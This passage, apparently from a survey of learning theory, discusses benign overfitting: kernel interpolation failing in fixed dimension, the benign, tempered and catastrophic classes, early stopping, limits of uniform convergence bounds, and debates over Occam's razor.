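### Failure in fixed dimension

Most of these guarantees assume that the dimension grows with the sample size, but a camera, for example, has a fixed number of pixels however many photographs it takes. In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) studied the fixed-dimension case for kernel machines with the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − z‖), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They proved that in any fixed odd dimension, the excess error of the minimum-norm fit stays above a positive constant as the sample grows, even if c is chosen after seeing the data. They expect the same in even dimensions, where the proof would need more advanced tools.

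The survey by Bartlett and colleagues compares the fitted function in one dimension to a rope hanging from nails set at the heights of the labels. The proof covers every kernel width in two cases, which depend on how the width compares with the gap between neighbouring inputs. With n inputs in d dimensions, this gap is about n^(−1/d). If the kernel is not much narrower than the gap, the fit is too smooth to return quickly to the true function after passing through a noisy label, so it is wrong over a constant share of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the fit sags towards zero between the inputs and loses a constant share of the true function.

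Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit (2022), in *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions*, found the same failure for a broad class of kernels that depend only on the difference between two inputs, including the Gaussian, Laplace and Cauchy kernels. They placed the inputs on an evenly spaced grid around a circle, or a product of circles in higher dimensions, which let them compute the error exactly, but real data sets are not laid out this way.

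A method that falls short of the best possible error may miss it by a little or by a lot. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) proposed three classes based on how the error changes as the training set grows. For comparison, the paper also included some methods that do not fit the data exactly.

| Class | Excess error in regression | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Falls to zero | Singular-weight smoothing; kernel regression with a ridge penalty; networks stopped early |
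| Tempered | Settles at a positive constant | One nearest neighbour; simplicial interpolation; Laplace kernel; networks trained to an exact fit |
| Catastrophic | Grows without limit | Gaussian kernel; regression at the interpolation threshold |

In classification, catastrophic means no better than a random guess. For kernel regression whose eigenvalues decay like k^(−α), Mallinar and colleagues calculated that the excess error from fitting noise settles at (α − 1)σ². Slow decay, with α close to 1, is therefore nearly benign, which agrees with the narrow condition in the linear theorem. For the Laplace kernel, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/d, where d is the input dimension. This helps to reconcile the negative theorems with experiments in which kernel machines fitted noisy digit labels exactly and still came close to the best possible error. The digit images have 784 pixels, so the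 permanent excess may be too small to see.

Mallinar and colleagues also tested neural networks. They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles, flipped a share of the training labels, and trained a Wide ResNet (a standard image network with extra-wide layers) until it fitted every label. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and even with more data it seemed to level off above its minimum. On handwritten digits sorted into two classes, the same simple network was tempered when trained to an exact fit and benign when training stopped after one pass through the data. A finite experiment can't rule out a very slow decline in error, but the evidence suggests that memorizing noisy labels makes ordinary networks somewhat less accurate, so "benign" is too generous a description.

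### From linear models to networks

Very wide neural networks are almost linear in their parameters, which is the main reason for thinking that theorems about linear regression might apply to them. Belkin illustrates this with a network of m hidden units and a single number x as input:

f(w, x) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ a(wᵢx)

Here a is a smooth nonlinear function, each vᵢ is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts the weights wᵢ. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal with entries ±x² a″(wᵢx)/√m. The largest curvature is therefore of order 1/√m and vanishes as the network widens. The gradient's m entries are also of order 1/√m, but its length combines all of them and stays of order 1. Within a distance R of the starting weights, the network differs from a linear function of w by at most R²/2 times the largest curvature. If training stays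 within that distance, a wide network behaves like a kernel machine with the tangent kernel computed at the start.

A similar result holds for deep networks with a linear output layer, but a nonlinear output or a single narrow layer destroys the near-linearity, however wide the rest of the network is. Training to the limit on the logistic loss also destroys it, because the parameters then grow without bound. Even where near-linearity holds, the theorem of Bartlett, Long and colleagues doesn't apply directly, because it assumes inputs built from independent components, and a network's gradient features don't have that structure.

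Other researchers have analysed particular networks. Song Mei and Andrea Montanari derived the test error of random-features regression in the limit where sample size and dimension grow in proportion, and their formulas reproduce the double descent curve. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin split the fit in such models into a low-degree polynomial part, which is useful for prediction, and a complex remainder, which fits the noise. *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* (Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, 2022) studies two-layer networks trained by gradient descent. According to Mallinar and colleagues, it shows that these networks can fit noisy data exactly and still come close to the best possible error on certain distributions, but the proof requires the number of examples to be at most of the order of the input dimension. It therefore leaves open the fixed-dimension case, where the kernel results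 are negative.

The near-linear picture may not describe the networks people use. In 2021 Belkin listed three possibilities. Networks may do something that no kernel machine can reproduce. They may be equivalent to kernel machines whose kernel depends on the training data. Or a fixed kernel, such as the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network, may approximate them well enough in practice. Many theorists already favoured the first possibility because the tangent kernel of a real network changes during training. Belkin replied that this change might be a side effect and need not mean the network is learning anything useful.

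Belkin later explored the second possibility by developing recursive feature machines with Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and others. These fit a kernel machine, measure which input directions most affect its predictions, stretch the kernel along those directions and fit again. This lets a kernel method learn features, which many researchers had considered the special strength of neural networks. Huang and Deng (2027) report in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* that research has shifted from the "lazy" regime, where the kernel stays fixed and features barely change, towards the dynamics of feature learning. The theory of benign overfitting is most complete for fixed kernels, the regime that now interests the field less.

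### Stopping before the exact fit

Even where an exact fit does little harm, stopping earlier may do better. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, by Wu, Bartlett, Telgarsky and Yu, proves a large gap between early stopping and exact fitting. The paper assumes Gaussian inputs, labels generated by a logistic model with a constant amount of noise, and at least as many parameters as examples. With a well-chosen stopping time, gradient descent approaches the lowest possible logistic loss on new data for every such problem, and its predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

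If training continues indefinitely, the parameter vector grows without limit, and the predicted probabilities move towards 0 and 1 even for inputs whose labels are almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wrong predictions made with such confidence incur huge losses, so the expected loss also grows without limit.

Fitting noisy labels exactly can still do harm when we count classification mistakes instead of measuring the loss, even though mistakes depend only on the direction of the parameter vector. For a broad class of these problems, early stopping needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error rate, while any linear classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many. The paper illustrates this with 1,000 examples and 2,000 input directions whose variances fall like 1/i². Test loss and test mistakes were both low at a suitable stopping time, and both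 rose as gradient descent went on to fit the labels exactly. A 1/i² decay is also too fast for benign overfitting in the linear regression theorem.

Early stopping works here much like a ridge penalty. For every stopping time, some penalty strength gives a solution whose length differs by a factor of at most about 3.4 and whose direction differs by at most 45 degrees. The proof picks the stopping time using the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the guarantee is for ideal tuning. Practitioners usually stop when the error on held-out data no longer improves. The gain depends on the model. For Laplace and Gaussian kernel machines, where both solutions are easy to compute, Belkin reports that early stopping brings a modest improvement at best.

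## How should classical learning theory be revised?

The classical guarantee bounds the gap between training error and test error using the capacity of the model class. A model that fits noisy labels exactly has zero training error, but its test error can't be below the noise floor, so its training error no longer indicates its test error. Belkin concludes that learning theory needs a different foundation. Others, including members of the same collaboration, think using the classical tools more carefully is enough.

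### Kernel machines with mostly random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers reported that standard image networks could fit completely random labels, which suggested that the networks' capacity was too large for any useful bound. But Belkin points out that theorists can restrict the analysis to functions that already fit the sample well, which form a much smaller set. This can give useful bounds for exact fits if the noise floor is close to zero, so noisy labels are a harder test.

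In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) tested kernel machines on data in which they had replaced a fraction of the labels with random ones. This leaves the best classifier unchanged and raises its error by a known amount. On handwritten digits with 80% of labels randomized, the best possible error rate is about 0.72, compared with 0.9 for random guessing. Even at this noise level, kernel machines that fitted all the training labels stayed close to the best possible error.

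If a fraction q of the labels in a noiseless two-class problem are randomized, half of those labels are wrong, so no classifier can have a test error below q/2. A classifier that fits the training data exactly has zero training error, so the gap between its training and test error equals its test error, and a valid bound on the gap must be at least q/2. To be useful, the bound must also be below 1/2, the error of a coin toss. At q = 0.1 the bound can be between 0.05 and 0.5. At q = 0.8 it must be between 0.4 and 0.5, so its constant must be right to within a factor of 1.25. More data doesn't relax this requirement. Typical bounds contain logarithmic factors and loose constants, and Belkin knew of no general bound that was precise enough. He also found it hard to see how a capacity term could depend on the noise level in the right way.

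Bounds based on the norm of the model have the same problem. In a synthetic problem with 50 input dimensions and two well-separated classes, adding 1% label noise increased the norm of the fit more than tenfold, yet its test error stayed at the best possible level. Belkin, Ma and Mandal also proved that with a Gaussian kernel, any function that fits noisy labels with a fixed margin has a norm above A exp(B n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the input dimension, and A and B are positive constants. Most norm-based bounds grow like a power of the norm divided by a power of n, so they diverge as n grows. But for images with hundreds of pixels, n^(1/d) hardly grows with n, so the measured norms are better evidence than the proven rate.

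How easily a kernel fit noise didn't predict its accuracy either. Fitting random digit labels took 7 passes through the data with the Laplace kernel and 873 with the Gaussian, but the two kernels had very similar test errors.

### What the impossibility results rule out

These experiments show that the known bounds are too loose, but not whether a tight bound could exist. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, began with a similar observation about networks. They trained a five-layer network on handwritten digits, one example at a time. As the number of training examples n grew, the network's test error fell like n^(−0.43), while two published bounds on the error rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

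They then proved that two-sided bounds, which limit how far test error can be above or below training error, cannot work in some problems. Their simplest example is a linear classifier trained on n examples. Each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is a random Gaussian vector with squared length of about 32, in far more than n dimensions. Training from zero weights produces the weight vector 2nu for the signal part. For the noise part, it produces the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

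On a new input, the signal contributes 4 towards the correct label, and the noise contributes almost nothing because the new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to those in the training set. On a training input, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise vector. Reversing the noise part of every training input gives a data set exactly as likely as the original, but the classifier scores about 4 − 32 = −28 on every example in it and so misclassifies them all.

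Uniform convergence requires training and test error to be close for every model in the class on every typical data set. Discarding a few unlucky data sets doesn't help, because nearly every data set has a reversed twin that causes the failure. So even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all with test error below ε, a two-sided bound can't be smaller than 1 − ε. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same failure in experiments with a network of 100,000 hidden units that separates two concentric spheres.

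Their result doesn't cover training with explicit regularization. It also doesn't cover truly one-sided bounds, which only limit how far test error can exceed training error, although they note that existing techniques are hard to make one-sided. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, pointed out why the exception for one-sided bounds matters. The reversed data make a good classifier look bad, but a guarantee of accuracy only has to rule out bad classifiers that look good.

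Bartlett and Long therefore considered any bound on excess error that depends only on the learned model, the sample size n and the confidence level. The bound must hold for a broad family of distributions and must not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. They proved that for minimum-norm linear regression, every such bound is sometimes very loose. On certain distributions with Gaussian inputs, the true excess error is at most of order 1/√n, yet for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

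The proof compares two situations that produce the same learned models. In one, inputs never repeat and overfitting is benign. In the other, all training and test inputs come from a finite list only a constant factor longer than the sample, so a test input often coincides with a training input. There, the model repeats the noisy label from training. Its squared error against a fresh label averages twice the noise variance, so the excess error stays above a constant. A bound computed from the model alone must be large enough to hold in the second situation, which makes it far too large for the benign one.

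This theorem concerns one linear method, and it does not rule out bounds that use the training error or facts about the distribution, such as the covariance eigenvalues in the theorem on benign overfitting. It is therefore narrower than Belkin's survey suggests in describing it as a proof that no good bounds can exist for a broad range of models.

### Uniform convergence over exact fits

Nathan Srebro, another principal investigator of the collaboration, took up that possibility with Lijia Zhou, Frederic Koehler and Danica Sutherland. They started with *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), which quotes Belkin as saying of uniform bounds tight enough to explain exact fitting that there is "no reason they should exist". The paper partly supports this view by proving that, in one linear setting, no ordinary uniform convergence bound can show that the minimum-norm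 solution approaches the noise floor. It then narrows the class to low-norm models that fit the sample exactly, and proves a tight bound for those. Theorists had used the same restriction for noiseless data since the 1980s.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. Let T be the average squared length of an input, and let B be at least the norm of the true coefficients w\*. With high probability, every exact fit w of norm at most B satisfies

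test error of w ≤ (1 + γ) · B²T/n

where γ tends to zero as n grows. Earlier work had implied a bound of almost the same form for general distributions, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. Here the constant tends to 1, which is the kind of precision Belkin's argument demands.

The bound also adapts to the noise level, because fitting noisier labels takes a coefficient vector with a larger norm. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and the inputs vary equally in many more than n directions. The exact fit with the smallest norm then has a squared norm of about nσ²/T, and substituting this for B² gives a bound of σ², the noise floor.

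When there is a signal, the bound for the minimum-norm solution is about (σ + ‖w\*‖√(T/n))², where T can leave out a few high-variance directions. This recovers benign overfitting under slightly weaker conditions than those of Bartlett, Long and their co-authors. The theory also covers exact fits with larger norms. In the benign cases, a fit with a norm 10% above the minimum has a test error of at most about 1.21σ², which is evidence that the low error comes from low norm rather than from some other property of the minimum-norm solution.

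Restricting the bound to exact fits also avoids the earlier impossibility results. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument pairs a classifier with reversed data that it gets entirely wrong, and the restricted class excludes this pair because the classifier doesn't fit the data. Bartlett and Long's argument applies to bounds that ignore training error. In their finite-list case, some inputs appear more than once with different labels, so no model can fit the sample exactly and the new bound doesn't have to hold for that sample. Koehler and colleagues add that their result bounds the gap between training and test error, whereas Bartlett and Long considered excess error.

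This answers Belkin convincingly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the bound should fail for other data, but their proof depends on the Gaussian assumption, so it doesn't cover the experiments on handwritten digits. The bound also departs from classical theory in how it uses training error. Every model in the restricted class has zero training error, so the norm has to be used instead to indicate how well a model will predict.

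### The case for continuity

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in the 2025 paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing generalization bounds and soft inductive biases already explain benign overfitting and double descent. A soft bias prefers some functions over others but, unlike a hard bias, removes none from the class. A flexible model with a soft bias toward simplicity can fit noise if necessary, but still learns a simple function when one fits the data.

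The bound Wilson uses gives each model its own penalty. Fix a code for describing models before seeing the data, and let k be the length in bits of the description of a model h. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

test error of h ≤ training error of h + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The number of parameters doesn't appear in the penalty. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 0.08 for a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe and 0.83 for one that takes 100,000 bits.

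This bound can explain good predictions on clean data, where a compressible model may fit nearly every label, but not the experiment with 80% random labels. In the two-class version, each label is wrong with probability 0.4, and recording such labels takes about 0.97 bits each. A model that fits all of them therefore needs a description of at least about 0.97n bits. This makes the penalty at least 0.58, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss. A soft bias may still explain why the kernel machines predict well, but this bound doesn't prove it.

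Alicia Curth, who led the critique of double descent's complexity axis, attributes part of the conflict with classical theory to how error is measured. In *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2025), she notes that classical statistical results often measure error at the same inputs used in training, with fresh labels. An exact fit repeats the old noisy labels at those inputs, so its expected squared error there is always 2σ², twice the noise floor, no matter how well it predicts elsewhere. For least squares with p features and n training examples, the variance at the training inputs is σ²p/n until p = n and then stays at σ², so it has no second descent. At new inputs, the effect of the noise can be much smaller. This difference helps to explain why exact fitting looked so unreasonable to statisticians, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over Vapnik's bounds,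 which have always been about new inputs.

### Choosing the smoothest fit

Belkin would replace Vapnik's framework with the principle of choosing, among the functions that fit the data perfectly, the one that is smoothest by some measure. This principle uses neither uniform convergence nor capacity control. He calls it a very pure form of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Kernel machines follow it exactly, because each kernel defines a norm that measures smoothness and the machine returns the perfect fit with the smallest norm. Belkin offers the principle as a conjecture and leaves open which measure of smoothness suits a given problem. In 2018, he and his co-authors wrote that it wasn't clear how to construct a comparable norm for deep networks.

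Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that this argument changes what "simple" means. In classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects it to prediction by showing that uniform convergence holds for every distribution if and only if the class has finite capacity. In the new accounts, simplicity is a property of a single function, and the three philosophers know of no theorem that connects it to good predictions. The two kinds of simplicity do not always coincide. The functions sin(αx) have only one parameter but form a class with infinite Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, while a short list of very complicated functions is a simple class.

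The simplicity of a single function also depends on how one describes it. In the earlier example with training input (1, 2) and label 5, the shortest exact fit is (1, 2). If the experimenter records the second coordinate in units ten times smaller, the input becomes (1, 20), and the shortest fit, converted back to the old units, is about (0.01, 2.49). Both fits match the training example, but for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts about 0.01.

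The approximation theorem for noiseless labels in the PNAS paper by Belkin and colleagues connects smoothness to accuracy only by assuming that the true function h\* is smooth in the same sense. The philosophers say the new accounts leave this kind of assumption unargued, so the theorem isn't a counterexample to their objection. The theorem bounds the error of a single function h that fits the training data exactly, and the bound grows with the norm of h. The proof uses the difference between h and h\*, which is zero at every training input. Between closely spaced zeros, a function can't become large unless its norm is large, and the norm of the difference is at most ‖h‖ + ‖h\*‖. The theorem requires h\* to belong to the kernel's function space. With a smooth kernel, a classification rule never does, because it jumps from one label to another. The theorem also doesn't cover noisy labels,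 the case that started the dispute.

Theorems that assume a data distribution do better because they allow noise. One example is the bound of Koehler and colleagues, which limits the test error of low-norm exact fits. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that norm-based bounds still treat simplicity as a property of a class of models, because the norm defines a class and the proof covers all of it. They add that such bounds are typically uninformative for exact fits. The bound of Koehler and colleagues is an exception, but only when the norm suits the problem. Changing the units of the inputs changes both T and ‖w\*‖, and a bad choice of units can make the bound useless.

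Sterkenburg and colleagues are right that the new theory depends on an assumption about the data, while the classical guarantee on the gap between training and test error holds for every distribution. But this may not count against the new theory, because any useful guarantee for exact fits has to assume something about the data. An exact fit has zero training error, so the gap equals its test error. A small gap under every distribution would therefore mean a low test error under every distribution, which is impossible.

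Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss several ways to justify such an assumption, from the claim that the world is simple to narrower claims about particular kinds of data. As examples, they cite a 2025 paper in which Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that deep networks succeed on photographs because natural images have a distinctive correlation structure that networks exploit well, and work by Damien Teney and co-workers, who found that the simplicity bias of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tabular data.
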